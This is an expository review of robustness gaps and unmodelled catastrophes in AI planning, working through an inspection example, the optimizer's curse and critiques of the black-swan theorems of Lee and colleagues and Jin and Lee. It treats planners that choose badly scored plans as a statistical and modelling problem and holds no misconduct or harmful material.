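# Robustness gaps and unmodelled catastrophic states in AI planning and decision-making

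## How a planner can be confident and wrong

A planner is any system that chooses actions by predicting and scoring their consequences, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a maintenance department with a spreadsheet. Its predictions depend on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. Most omissions do little harm. But if the model omits, rules out or greatly underestimates a rare disaster, the planner can give a high score to a plan that leads to that disaster, and then choose it. Writers on AI safety often call such an event a black swan, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's informal term for an extreme event outside an observer's expectations.

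### States, actions, policies and values

The standard formal setting for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the model includes. An *action* is something the planner can do in that state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. *Rewards* are numbers assigned to what happens, negative for bad outcomes. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

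A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its *value* is the expected total reward of following it. With V(π, M) for the value of policy π in model M, and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps:

V(π, M) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over every possible course of events, each weighted by its probability in M. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, lets a modeller give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

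A minimal example of the problem is a machine that is either working or ruined. Its operator decides once whether to inspect it, and there is no discounting. Inspecting gives a reward of −1 and prevents ruin. Skipping the inspection leads to ruin with probability 0.01, for a reward of −1,000, and otherwise gives 0. The expected value of inspecting is −1, and that of skipping is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10. The best policy is therefore to inspect, even though skipping gives a higher reward 99 times in 100.

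### The true model and the perceived model

The *true model* is the world as it is, and the *perceived model* is the world as the planner or its designers represent it. Nobody has the true model of anything complicated; the theory uses it as a standard of comparison. The perceived model need not belong to a machine. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025) also uses it to represent the beliefs of a research group, a company or a whole community.

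Suppose the perceived model gives ruin probability zero. Skipping now scores 0 and inspecting still scores −1, so the planner skips, expects to lose nothing, and in truth faces an average loss of 10. The measure of the damage is what Jin and Lee call the robustness gap: the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that looks best in the perceived model. If M is the true model and M′ the perceived one, π the best policy in M and π′ the best policy in M′, then

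robustness gap = V(π, M) − V(π′, M)

In the inspection example, the gap is −1 − (−10) = 9. Both terms are values in the true model, and the perceived model only determines the choice of π′. The gap is different from the *value error*, which is the difference between one policy's value in the perceived model and its value in the true model. The value error is 0 − (−10) = 10 for skipping and zero for inspecting. The planner cannot compute the gap or the value error by itself, because both depend on the true model, M.

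Zero probability is one of three ways in which a model can fail to cover a state. The state can be absent altogether, so that the model has no entry for "ruined". It can be present with probability zero. Or it can be present, with the right probability, and priced far too mildly. Jin and Lee fold all of these into their working description of a black swan, and in the inspection example all of them lead to the same choice:

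| Perceived model | Score for inspecting | Score for skipping | Choice | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the true model | −1 | −10 | inspect | 0 |
| Ruin absent | −1 | 0 | skip | 9 |
| Ruin present, probability zero | −1 | 0 | skip | 9 |
| Ruin present, priced at 50 | −1 | −0.5 | skip | 9 |
| Ruin present, priced at 200 | −1 | −2 | inspect | 0 |

The last row shows that the gap does not grow smoothly with the error. A planner that estimates the loss from ruin at a fifth of its true size still inspects, so its mistake does no harm. It skips the inspection only when the perceived probability of ruin times the perceived loss from ruin falls below 1, the loss from inspecting. The gap then jumps to 9 and stays there as the error grows.

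A gap can also come from too much caution. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an insurance example with nearly the same arithmetic, in which a person faces a 1% risk of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. Going without cover has an expected value of −10 and buying it −15, yet the theory of choice that the paper draws on predicts that most people would buy. Their robustness gap is 5, even though no catastrophe has occurred. A positive gap therefore shows that the perceived model led to a worse policy, but not whether a catastrophe was involved.

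The two middle rows, absent and probability zero, have identical scores for a general reason. Lee and colleagues point out that one can add an unperceived state to any model and set the probability of reaching it to zero without changing any decision, because no predicted course of events passes through that state. The two cases differ when somebody tries to repair the model, because a reviewer can query a zero and a designer can raise it, while an absent state has no entry to query.

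Economists and computer scientists call this second condition *unawareness*, meaning that a state or action is missing from one's model rather than assigned a low probability. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the MDP to a decision maker who starts with only some of the states and actions and can discover more, such as an insurance buyer who does not know all the contingencies. The paper deals mostly with undiscovered actions. It says that undiscovered states cause no major problems, because a planner that reaches a new state can add it to its model and continue with standard learning methods. That seems right for a video game, but it fails for the machine, where the visit that would teach the planner about ruin also incurs the loss of 1,000. RMAX, the standard algorithm that the paper builds on, counts an action in a state as known only after trying it there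 many times, so it is poorly suited to learning about events that happen only once.

A model can assign ruin a probability of zero even if nobody was careless. If each skipped inspection carries a 1% chance of ruin, an operator who skips 100 inspections has a 37% chance of seeing no ruin (0.99 to the power 100). A model that sets its probabilities to the observed frequencies will then estimate the risk of skipping as zero.

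### Why the score gives no warning

A planner scores an action by averaging over the outcomes in its model, so an outcome missing from the model contributes nothing to the score. The planner that skips is confident in the sense that it predicts 0 with no spread, because its model leaves out ruin. If the model gave ruin a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1, a cautious decision rule could act on that uncertainty, but it can't do so when the state is missing.

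More computation does not help a planner find a failure that its model leaves out. The planner can simulate a million skipped inspections, and the machine will still be working at the end of every simulation. In more complex problems, extra computation can do harm, since a longer search has more chances to find a plan that scores well because the model is wrong about it.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planning with *latent world models*, neural networks that predict the next camera images as compressed codes instead of pixels. In one task, Wall, the planner steers a simulated agent through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. The experimenters ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after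 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The round-30 plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

The model's own predictions gave little warning that a plan would fail, and the failing plans had realistic predicted endings. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation of failing plans from good ones, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall, and the best of the other prediction-based scores reached 0.56. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the best was 0.63.

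On Wall, the cause was an error in the training data. The stored positions moved half as far as the agent in the images did, so the model underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the search settled on actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data still looked normal. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and retrained the model, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82. They also raised it to 0.76 without changing the model, by training a second, small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions did not match. This also takes extra computation, but it adds a check that was missing from the planner's score.

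Seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Letting the planner look at the real scene and plan again also recovered a good deal (on Cube, success rose from 0.64 to 0.70). Replanning helps because a failed plan in these simulations only uses up an attempt. None of the tasks includes a ruined machine as a possible outcome, so the experiment provides evidence that the score can fail to flag a bad plan, but little evidence about how much harm can result.

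*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment with a similar result. Across 16 test situations, giving one planning decision 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement led to 9, 8 and 7 successes respectively, and the additional rounds turned no failure into a success. All the changes in outcome came from a single scene, so the experiment illustrates the problem but gives little basis for estimating how often it occurs. In that scene, the predicted cost fell by roughly half or more as success turned to failure.

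### The optimizer's curse

Long searches go wrong partly because of a statistical effect that does not depend on neural networks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors in each estimate average out to zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is favourable.

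*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof along with the original figures. The option with the highest estimate, the winner, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. So the winner's overshoot, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overshoot averages zero, so the winner's average overshoot is zero or more.

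The size of the overestimate depends on how many options are compared. If the options have equal true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Equal true values are the worst case. When the values differ, the best option is chosen more often and the overestimate shrinks. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 printed in their 2006 article.

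Errors that all options share weaken the curse. If two equally good options are each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated, by the same amount, independent errors make the winner's estimate too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err together, the figure is 50% and the average overshoot is zero. Similarly, a model that omits a dangerous state to which every plan is equally exposed will overestimate all the plans but may still rank them correctly. Omitting a danger that threatens only some plans is more harmful because it inflates the estimates of those plans alone, which favours them in the ranking.

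A planner might have to choose among ten maintenance plans for the machine. Nine have a true value of −2 each, and the model scores them correctly. The tenth skips inspection and has a true value of −10, but the model doesn't include ruin, so it scores the plan 0. The planner always picks the tenth plan because it has the highest score.

The optimizer's curse, as Smith and Winkler described it, needs only random error, but a missing state is a systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this harder case, with an example that resembles ruin. The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until just short of the maximum, then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data. If the benefit peaks at 100, at 99% of the maximum dose, the line's typical error is about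 6, so it passes any ordinary test of accuracy. The optimizer then chooses the maximum dose, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 but the patient gets none. The model is badly wrong on only about 1% of the dose range, but the optimizer always chooses a dose in that part.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the data were already unlimited. Fitting a second line to fresh data and using it to check the first does not help either, because the two lines are identical. Bastani and colleagues found 55 articles from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported how much it would improve matters. Of these, 53 evaluated the policy with a model of this sort, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the policy. Bastani and colleagues then simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could beat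 random assignment, and the model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%.

Random error, by contrast, shrinks with more data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small set of test questions. When they reused the same 16 questions for selection, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Adding questions would not have the same effect on a danger that none of them covers.

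As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement, combining it with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth, and choosing by the result. This pulls estimates that look too good back towards the typical value. If the prior and the description of the errors are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities are supposed to come from, and the question is hard to avoid in the inspection example. A prior drawn from a long record of machines that happened not to break would pull the score for skipping the inspection towards other scores near zero. It would pull the score towards −10 only if somebody had already included ruin in the prior.

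## Rare catastrophes in an unchanging world: the definition of Lee and co-authors

The machine in the inspection example never changes, so each skipped inspection carries the same 1% chance of ruin. The planner that skips inspections goes wrong only because its model has the wrong probability. According to Lee and colleagues, most algorithmic work on black swans instead assumes a world that changes until an old model no longer fits. In a paper first posted in July 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they propose that black swans can also arise in an unchanging world, from misperceiving an event's reward and likelihood.

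An "unchanging" world here is a *stationary* MDP, in which the state can change but the transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every step. Lee and colleagues call a black swan in such a world an S-black swan. The S probably stands for "spatial", since an earlier abstract uses the term "spatial black swan". Their title mentions "human irrationality", but an appendix defines this as rational behaviour based on a false belief, which exactly describes the skipping planner.

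The distinction between changing and unchanging worlds is less clear than the hypothesis implies. The paper states that every black swan is an S-black swan over some interval of time, but that interval may be a single moment, too short for anything to change. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for the error than for sorting disasters into two kinds.

### The Lehman Brothers illustration

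The paper opens with the bankruptcy of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. According to Lee and colleagues, the bank declared bankruptcy within 72 hours and without any precursor, and only investors' perception of it changed in those three days. A footnote adds that the bank's "loss endurance", which the US government put at 11.7%, stayed constant. On this account, investors had made the best decisions they could given a false perception of the bank, and those decisions turned out to be bad once that perception was corrected.

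The story fits the general idea that losses can build up behind a mistaken belief, but it gives much weaker support to the claim about an unchanging world. A constant ratio shows that one feature of the bank's state did not change for three days. Stationarity requires constant transition probabilities, such as the chance that a bank in that state fails. That chance depends on what lenders believe, because a bank that relies on short-term borrowing fails when its lenders stop lending. A change in their perception is therefore also a change in the bank's situation.

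There were also warnings before Lehman failed. Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, had needed a rescue in March 2008, and Lehman reported a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion in June. Investors were buying insurance against a Lehman default months before it happened, so they considered a default possible.

An appendix describes a case that fits better. In May 1961 Victor Prather and another pilot rode a balloon to 113,720 feet to test a space suit. During the ocean landing Prather opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when his suit flooded. Nothing about suits or seawater had changed, and the planners had treated an open faceplate as a minor detail. But this is a single case picked with hindsight, and the paper gives no evidence of what probability anyone had assigned to such an accident beforehand.

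### Two distortions

The mathematics of misperception comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. An expected-reward planner weights the value of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, a person distorts both numbers first. A function u replaces the value of each outcome, and a function w replaces its probability with a decision weight. The later, cumulative version of the theory applies w to running totals, so that the weights still sum to one:

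weight of outcome i = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

Lee and colleagues treat both functions as errors of perception. They write u⁺ and w⁺ for gains and u⁻ and w⁻ for losses, and only the loss versions matter for disasters. Their u⁻ is steep near zero and flattens as losses grow, so it exaggerates small losses and can understate huge ones. Their w⁻ runs from 0 to 1, and it understates the probability of rare losses and overstates that of common ones.

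In prospect theory, u describes a taste and has no natural unit, since multiplying it by ten leaves every choice the same. There is therefore no fact about whether a person who feels a loss of 1,000 as 500 has made an error. But a planner with an explicit figure for the loss from ruin can be in error, because that figure and the actual loss are in the same units.

### Three models

The framework has three models. The true model M is the world. In the perceived model M′, u distorts the rewards and w distorts how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. The planner learns the estimated model from data that come from M′, so perception comes before learning. Lee and colleagues describe the distortion as a substitution, in which the planner records a different state from the one that occurred.

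For example, if the operator records every ruined machine as working, a log of a million skipped inspections will contain no ruin, and even the best statistical analysis of that log will estimate a ruin rate of zero. The paper calls the distance between M and M′ the *perception gap*, and the distance between M′ and the estimated model the *estimation gap*.

### The two conditions

An S-black swan is a state-action pair in a stationary world that meets a condition on its loss and a condition on its probability (Definition 4). The loss condition is

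R(s, a) − u⁻(R(s, a)) < −C

where R(s, a) is the true reward for taking action a in state s, u⁻(R(s, a)) is the perceived reward, and C is a large positive constant that the modeller picks. In words, the true loss exceeds the perceived loss by more than C. If ruin costs 1,000 and the planner prices it at 50, the left side is −950, so ruin meets the condition for any C below 950. Lee and colleagues label this condition "high-risk", but it measures the size of the mistake and not the size of the loss. A correctly priced loss of a million does not meet it.

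The probability condition needs a ranking. List all state-action pairs from rarest to most common under the policy in use, write P₁, P₂ and so on for their probabilities, and suppose that the pair in question is number k. The condition is

w⁻(P₁ + … + Pₖ) = w⁻(P₁ + … + Pₖ₋₁), yet 0 < Pₖ < ε

The weight of a pair is the difference between two running totals. The equality means that this weight is zero, so the planner treats the pair as impossible. The rest of the condition requires that the pair does occur, with a probability below some small ε. Given the shape of w⁻, a rare pair can have zero weight only if w⁻ is flat from zero up to that point. A planner with an S-black swan therefore also ignores every rarer loss.

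The probabilities also depend on the policy. Ruin can be an S-black swan for an operator who skips inspections, but not for one who always inspects and so never encounters it.

Because the definition requires both conditions, it excludes many errors. If a planner gives ruin probability zero but correctly assigns it a loss of 1,000, its perceived and true rewards agree, so the loss condition fails. If a planner has the right probability but assigns ruin a loss of 50, the probability condition fails. Neither planner has an S-black swan, yet both skip the inspection and have a robustness gap of 9. A planner that makes both errors satisfies the definition, and its gap is also 9, because the loss assigned to an outcome has no effect when its probability is zero. Even a state missing from the model may not qualify, because Lee and colleagues add such a state to the perceived model with its true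 reward, so the planner values it correctly.

Lee and co-authors call a perception "safe" if it leaves no S-black swans. A planner can be safe in this sense and still lose the machine. Suppose it correctly values the loss from ruin at 1,000 but shrinks the probability from 1% to 0.05%. Neither condition for an S-black swan holds, because the loss is correct and the probability weight is not zero. Skipping the inspection then scores −0.5, which beats the −1 for inspecting, and the gap is again 9. The definition covers one cause of bad choices, so the absence of S-black swans does not show that a choice is good.

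### When a distortion changes the choice

With a single decision and an immediate reward, distortion doesn't change which action is best (Theorem 1), because the planner only compares known rewards and u never reverses their order. Lee and colleagues infer that a short horizon may reduce the influence of irrationality, but their one-decision setting involves no uncertainty. The inspection example also has one decision, and a distorted probability matters there because the decision's consequence is uncertain.

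Theorem 2 extends the result to any number of decisions in a world with only two states. The proof works backwards from the last step. If one state is better to be in than the other, the best action is the one most likely to lead there. Because w preserves the order of the probabilities, the same action is best in the distorted model.

That reasoning is sound only if actions carry no immediate penalty. The appendix proof sets all rewards before the last step to zero, citing a section whose number is missing, but the theorem in the main text does not mention this restriction. Without this restriction, the inspection example is a counterexample. It has two states, working and ruined, and inspecting carries an immediate penalty of 1. Once w reduces the 1% chance of ruin to less than 0.1%, the calculated benefit of avoiding ruin is smaller than that penalty, so the planner switches to skipping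 the inspection.

A modeller could avoid the up-front cost by representing it as a state. The paper does this in its insurance example, where "premium paid" is a state worth −15, alongside an undamaged state and a state of loss. Written the same way, the inspection example has three states and no early rewards, and Theorem 2 no longer covers it, even though the decision is the same. The number of states is a poor guide to how vulnerable a planner is, because it depends partly on how the problem is written.

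The theorem has another weakness, which remains when early rewards are zero. The proof assumes that w gives a larger probability a strictly larger weight, but the definition of an S-black swan contradicts this by requiring w⁻ to be flat near zero. Suppose inspections were free. Inspecting would be best, since it leaves no chance of ruin and skipping leaves a 1% chance. But w⁻ gives both probabilities a weight of 0, so the two actions tie, and a planner that breaks ties by tossing a coin loses 5 on average.

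With three states and two steps, the best policy can change even if the planner perceives every reward correctly (Theorem 3). The proof, by contradiction, shows that if the true and distorted models agreed on the best action for every possible set of rewards, w would have to equal the true probability everywhere. Any distortion therefore changes the choice in at least one decision problem. The theorem does not quantify the damage, which may be tiny and need not involve a rare event.

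Lee and colleagues conclude from the three theorems that the departure from the best policy increases with the number of states or the length of the horizon, which is more than they proved. Two of the theorems rule out a departure in small problems, under important assumptions, and Theorem 3 shows that one is possible in a slightly larger problem, but none of them measures how the departure grows.

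### More data, same mistake

The paper's main finding is Theorem 4, which separates the two gaps. As a planner collects more data, its estimate of a policy's value converges to the policy's value in the perceived model. That value can still differ from the policy's value in the true model, and more data of the same kind will not remove the difference. The maintenance log is the simplest case.

The appendix also gives a rate of convergence. After t observations, the chance of an estimation error larger than e is at most 4 × exp(−te²/2c²), where c is roughly the largest perceived gain or loss. To guarantee an estimate within 1 of the perceived value with 95% confidence, the planner needs about 8.8 million observations if it sets the loss from ruin at 1,000, but only about 22,000 if it sets it at 50. A planner that underestimates the worst case in this way therefore reaches a precise estimate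 400 times sooner, but of a value calculated from the wrong loss.

For the error that remains, Lee and colleagues derive a lower bound. Up to a constant factor, the distance between the perceived and true values of a policy is at least

[(Rmax − B) × εmin − B × ε] × (Rmax − B) × C / Rmax²

Rmax is the largest possible loss, and B is the size of loss beyond which the planner understates losses by more than C. As before, ε is the upper limit on the probability of an S-black swan, and εmin is the smallest probability that any of them has. The bound rises with C and εmin because worse understatement and more frequent events both do more damage.

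The bound is informative only if the term in square brackets is positive. The theorem's phrase "under specific conditions" covers this requirement. Because εmin is smaller than ε, the term can be positive only if B is less than half of Rmax. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 and the planner badly understates only losses above 500, the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out. This is awkward for a theory of extreme events, because understating only the most extreme losses is the case one would most want it to cover.

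The bound also concerns the value error of one fixed policy, and a value error need not lead to a bad choice. The planner that sets the loss from ruin at 200 has a value error of 8 for skipping, yet it still inspects, and its robustness gap is zero. The bound therefore does not imply a limit on how closely a planner can approximate the true optimal policy, although Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) present it as one in their talk slides, *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*.

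### Do people underweight rare disasters?

An S-black swan requires a planner that gives a rare loss too little weight. Lee and colleagues introduce prospect theory as describing the opposite tendency, that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events, and their insurance example depends on it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weighting function from people's choices between gambles with stated odds. The function had a similar shape for gains and losses, with too much weight on small probabilities and too little on large ones.

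By their median estimates, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%. In the insurance example, going without cover then has a value of about −39 and paying the premium about −24, so the theory predicts that people will buy. This prediction results entirely from overweighting the rare loss. With a weight of 1%, going without cover would have a value of about −10, and the theory would predict that people decline.

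To allow for S-black swans, Lee and colleagues invert the probability weighting curve for losses, so that people overweight rare gains and underweight rare losses. They present these constraints as core observations of cumulative prospect theory, but the 1992 estimates show people overweighting rare losses too. Only one of their everyday examples shows the underweighting that the definition requires: a worker in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident and underestimates the risk of one. In the other examples, people who follow the news may overestimate the chance of a plane crash, and lottery players may misjudge their chance of winning because they hear so much about winners.

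The insurance buyer knows that the probability is 1%, while the worker has only a run of days without accidents. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues tested this difference in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some participants read the odds of two options. Others had to learn about the options by pressing buttons. Each press showed one sample outcome, and they could press as often as they liked before making a single real choice. When the options were a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, most participants who had read the odds took the sure loss, while most who had sampled took the gamble.

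Small samples explain much of this. Participants typically drew about 15 times in total, or about seven times from each option, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an event with a probability of 10%. Participants also gave more weight to their latest draws, which makes it easier to neglect a rare event they did see.

A planner that learns probabilities from samples is in a similar position. If it has 20 records of skipped inspections, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains a ruin. Otherwise, at least one does, and the planner estimates the risk at 5% or more. The average estimate across many such planners is correct, but most of the planners are too optimistic and a few are far too pessimistic. A single fixed curve w does not describe this variation well.

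A planner that misses an event because its sample is small has made an estimation error. By Theorem 4, such errors disappear with more data, which is a further difficulty for the theory. The error persists only if something keeps the event out of the record however long the record grows. For example, a company might keep logs only for machines still in service, so that ruined ones drop out. Lee and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a system that predicts blood sugar may miss a rare and dangerous drop if its designers chose input signals that do not reflect the underlying process. Hertwig's experiment therefore shows how a learner can come to ignore a rare loss, but not that the learner would go on ignoring it after thousands of draws.

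### How long until the event occurs

If an event has an independent chance p of occurring at each step, it fails to occur at one step with probability 1 − p, at two steps running with probability (1 − p)², and at t steps running with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. Hence

probability of at least one event in t steps = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

To reach a target probability δ, the number of steps must satisfy t ≥ log(1 − δ) / log(1 − p). For a machine with a 1% chance of ruin per skipped inspection, the chance of ruin passes 50% after 69 skips and 95% after 299. When the number of steps is about 1/p, the chance is about 63%, however small p is:

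| Chance per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The formula applies to training as well as to use. If a planner is trained on 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that they include no instance of an event that occurs once in 10,000 steps. If the planner then runs for a million steps, the event is almost certain to occur. A system that runs for far more steps than its training data covers can easily meet a disaster missing from that data, even if the world has not changed.

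Theorem 5 addresses the same question of waiting time, and Lee and colleagues use it to advise how often people should correct their perception. The published bound on the number of steps needed is

t ≥ log(δ / pmin) / log(1 − pmax) + 1

where pmin and pmax are lower and upper limits on the chance per step. This cannot be right. The denominator is negative, so the fraction is negative whenever δ is larger than pmin. With both limits at 0.01 and a target of 50%, the bound comes to t ≥ −388. Every positive number of steps satisfies that, including a single step, which gives a 1% chance.

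The proof contains two errors. It uses the probability that the event first occurs at exactly step t, which is (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹p and never exceeds p, but the theorem concerns an event at any time up to step t. It then divides an inequality by a negative number without reversing the inequality. The talk by Lee and colleagues has the same bound. The elementary formula corrects it. If the chance at each step is at least pmin, whatever happened before, then log(1 − δ) / log(1 − pmin) steps are enough for the event to occur with probability at least δ. The qualitative advice to correct earlier and more often when events are more probable still holds.

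The assumptions are harder to fix. The theorem requires that the optimal policy can lead from any state to any other in one step, which excludes permanent ruin. It also counts steps under the optimal policy, which in the inspection example inspects and never reaches ruin. An operator who follows the mistaken policy is the one in danger, and may be unable to correct it after the first ruin.

### Changing the weights

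Lee and colleagues argue that existing methods for cautious planning do not solve the problem. One such method penalises plans whose total reward has a high variance, and they object that rare events hardly affect the variance. But a rare event affects it a great deal in the inspection example, where a 1% chance of losing 1,000 gives skipping a variance of 9,900, against zero for inspecting. Even a small penalty would therefore count heavily against skipping. The penalty does not help, however, if the planner gives ruin zero probability, because it then predicts no variance.

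In the talk, Lee and colleagues more directly advise overestimating the likelihood of high-risk events that have zero probability in the training data. This would give the planner something like the bias that Tversky and Kahneman measured in people. With a weight of 4% on ruin, skipping the inspection scores −40, so the planner inspects. The bias does harm only when protection costs between 10 and 40, as in the insurance example, where the buyer overpays by 5. That is a modest price for avoiding a loss of 1,000. But a planner can exaggerate the probability of ruin only if somebody has included ruin among the possible events.

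## The robustness gap of Jin and Lee, and whether catastrophe is inevitable

Lee and colleagues define a black swan as a state-action pair that the planner misperceives. Jin and Lee's position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML defines it by its effect on the choice of policy. Under its Definition 3.1, a black swan event occurs when the robustness gap is large at some time t. The time matters because the gap can change whenever people revise the perceived model.

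This definition covers planners that the earlier one missed, such as the one that assigns ruin the correct value but gives it probability zero. That planner's gap of 9 meets Definition 3.1 if 9 is large, but the definition sets no threshold.

However, the gap is an average over everything that could happen, rather than a single event, so the operator who skips has a gap of 9 even in the 99 cases out of 100 where the machine keeps working. A disaster can also happen without a gap. If inspecting cost 15 instead of 1, skipping, with a true value of −10, would be the best policy, and a planner that ignores ruin would pick it for the wrong reason. Its gap would be zero, yet one time in 100 it would lose 1,000 through an outcome its model left out. That loss fits Taleb's informal idea of a black swan but not Definition 3.1.

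### The gap in three terms

Corollary 3.4 links the robustness gap to the value errors of two policies. As before, π is the best policy in the true model M, and π′ the best policy in the perceived model M′. Adding and subtracting the two policies' perceived values splits the gap into three terms:

V(π, M) − V(π′, M) = [V(π′, M′) − V(π′, M)] − [V(π′, M′) − V(π, M′)] − [V(π, M′) − V(π, M)]

The first bracket is how much the planner overestimates the policy it chose, π′. The second is how much higher π′ scores in M′ than the truly best policy, which is never negative because π′ has the highest score in M′. The third is how much the planner overestimates the truly best policy.

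Jin and Lee do not assume that anyone knows these amounts exactly. They suppose that the value error of the chosen policy is at least c, its perceived advantage is at most d, and the value error of the best policy is at most e, whichever direction the errors take. Then

robustness gap ≥ c − d − e

In the original inspection example, the planner overestimates the value of skipping by 10, estimates that skipping is better than inspecting by 1, and makes no error in the value of inspecting. The bound is 10 − 1 − 0 = 9, which equals the gap.

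The bound is looser if the planner also undervalues the best policy. Suppose it estimates that inspecting costs 3. The perceived advantage of skipping is then 3 and the value error of inspecting is 2, so the bound falls to 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, while the gap is still 9. The bound subtracts the error of 2 even though that error makes the better policy look worse.

The corollary shows that the gap is positive only if c is greater than d + e, and this condition is an assumption. To support a positive c, Jin and Lee cite a shortened form of the lower bound of Lee and colleagues, the smallest probability of a black swan times the severity of the distortion. This omits the bracketed expression that can make the full bound negative. Even a large c would not guarantee a positive gap. When inspecting costs 15, skipping is both the chosen policy and the best one, so c and e are both 10, d is 0, and the gap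 is zero.

Jin and Lee conclude that people should correct the distortions until the perceived model approaches the true one. The corollary also has a more modest use, because a planner can compute d from its own scores. In the inspection example, skipping leads by only 1. If the score for inspecting is reliable, skipping is the wrong choice whenever its score is more than 1 too high. A reviewer can see that narrow margin before any machine breaks, but can't tell from it whether the score for skipping is wrong.

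### What the gap leaves out

Because a value is an average, a frequent small loss can produce the same gap as a rare catastrophic one. A 50% chance of losing 20 and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 10. If a planner ignores either risk to avoid a certain loss of 1, its gap is 9. Over ten decisions, an operator facing the smaller loss has a 99.9% chance of suffering it at least once, and can then choose differently, whereas an operator facing the larger loss has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

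A missed gain counts in the same way. If an operator pays 1 to inspect a machine, unaware that a buyer would have paid 8 for it, the gap is again 9, although the operator is in no danger. Small amounts of waste also add up. Without discounting, a policy that wastes 0.01 per step has a gap of 1,000 after 100,000 steps, as much as the loss from a ruined machine.

The explanation after Definition 3.1 is narrower than the definition itself. It describes a chosen policy that leads to states with very bad rewards, which the planner perceives as far less severe. Making this a formal condition would exclude the missed sale and the slow waste. But like Lee and colleagues' definition, it would also exclude a planner that correctly judges how bad ruin would be but treats it as impossible. A condition on the true size of the worst losses, regardless of the planner's beliefs about them, would exclude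 the first two cases and include the third.

### A substitute for the true model

Because the true model is unknown in the cases that matter, Jin and Lee allow a second model, the *comparator*, to take the place of M. The comparator can be the true environment, for theoretical purposes, or the best model the community can feasibly build. The measured gap is the value of the comparator's best policy minus the value of the planner's policy, both calculated in the comparator.

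This works for hazards that somebody already knows about. If an engineer's detailed simulator includes ruin and the planner's simpler model does not, the comparison shows a gap of 9 before any accident happens. But if the best feasible model also omits ruin, skipping is the best policy under that model, and the measured gap is zero. If a maintenance log leaves out ruined machines, the people who build the best feasible model could miss ruin as easily as the planner does.

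Other researchers use "robustness gap" for quantities they can calculate without the true model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, the term refers to the accuracy that image classifiers lose when the kind of test image changes. In robust reinforcement learning, where planners prepare for the worst model in a given set, *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) has a theorem called "Robustness Gap". The theorem compares the worst-case value of the policy that is best in the designers' central or *nominal* model with that of the policy that is best in the worst case. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the drop in a single policy's return from nominal to worst-case conditions, for example to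 10% of the nominal return, and calls this drop a "performance gap".

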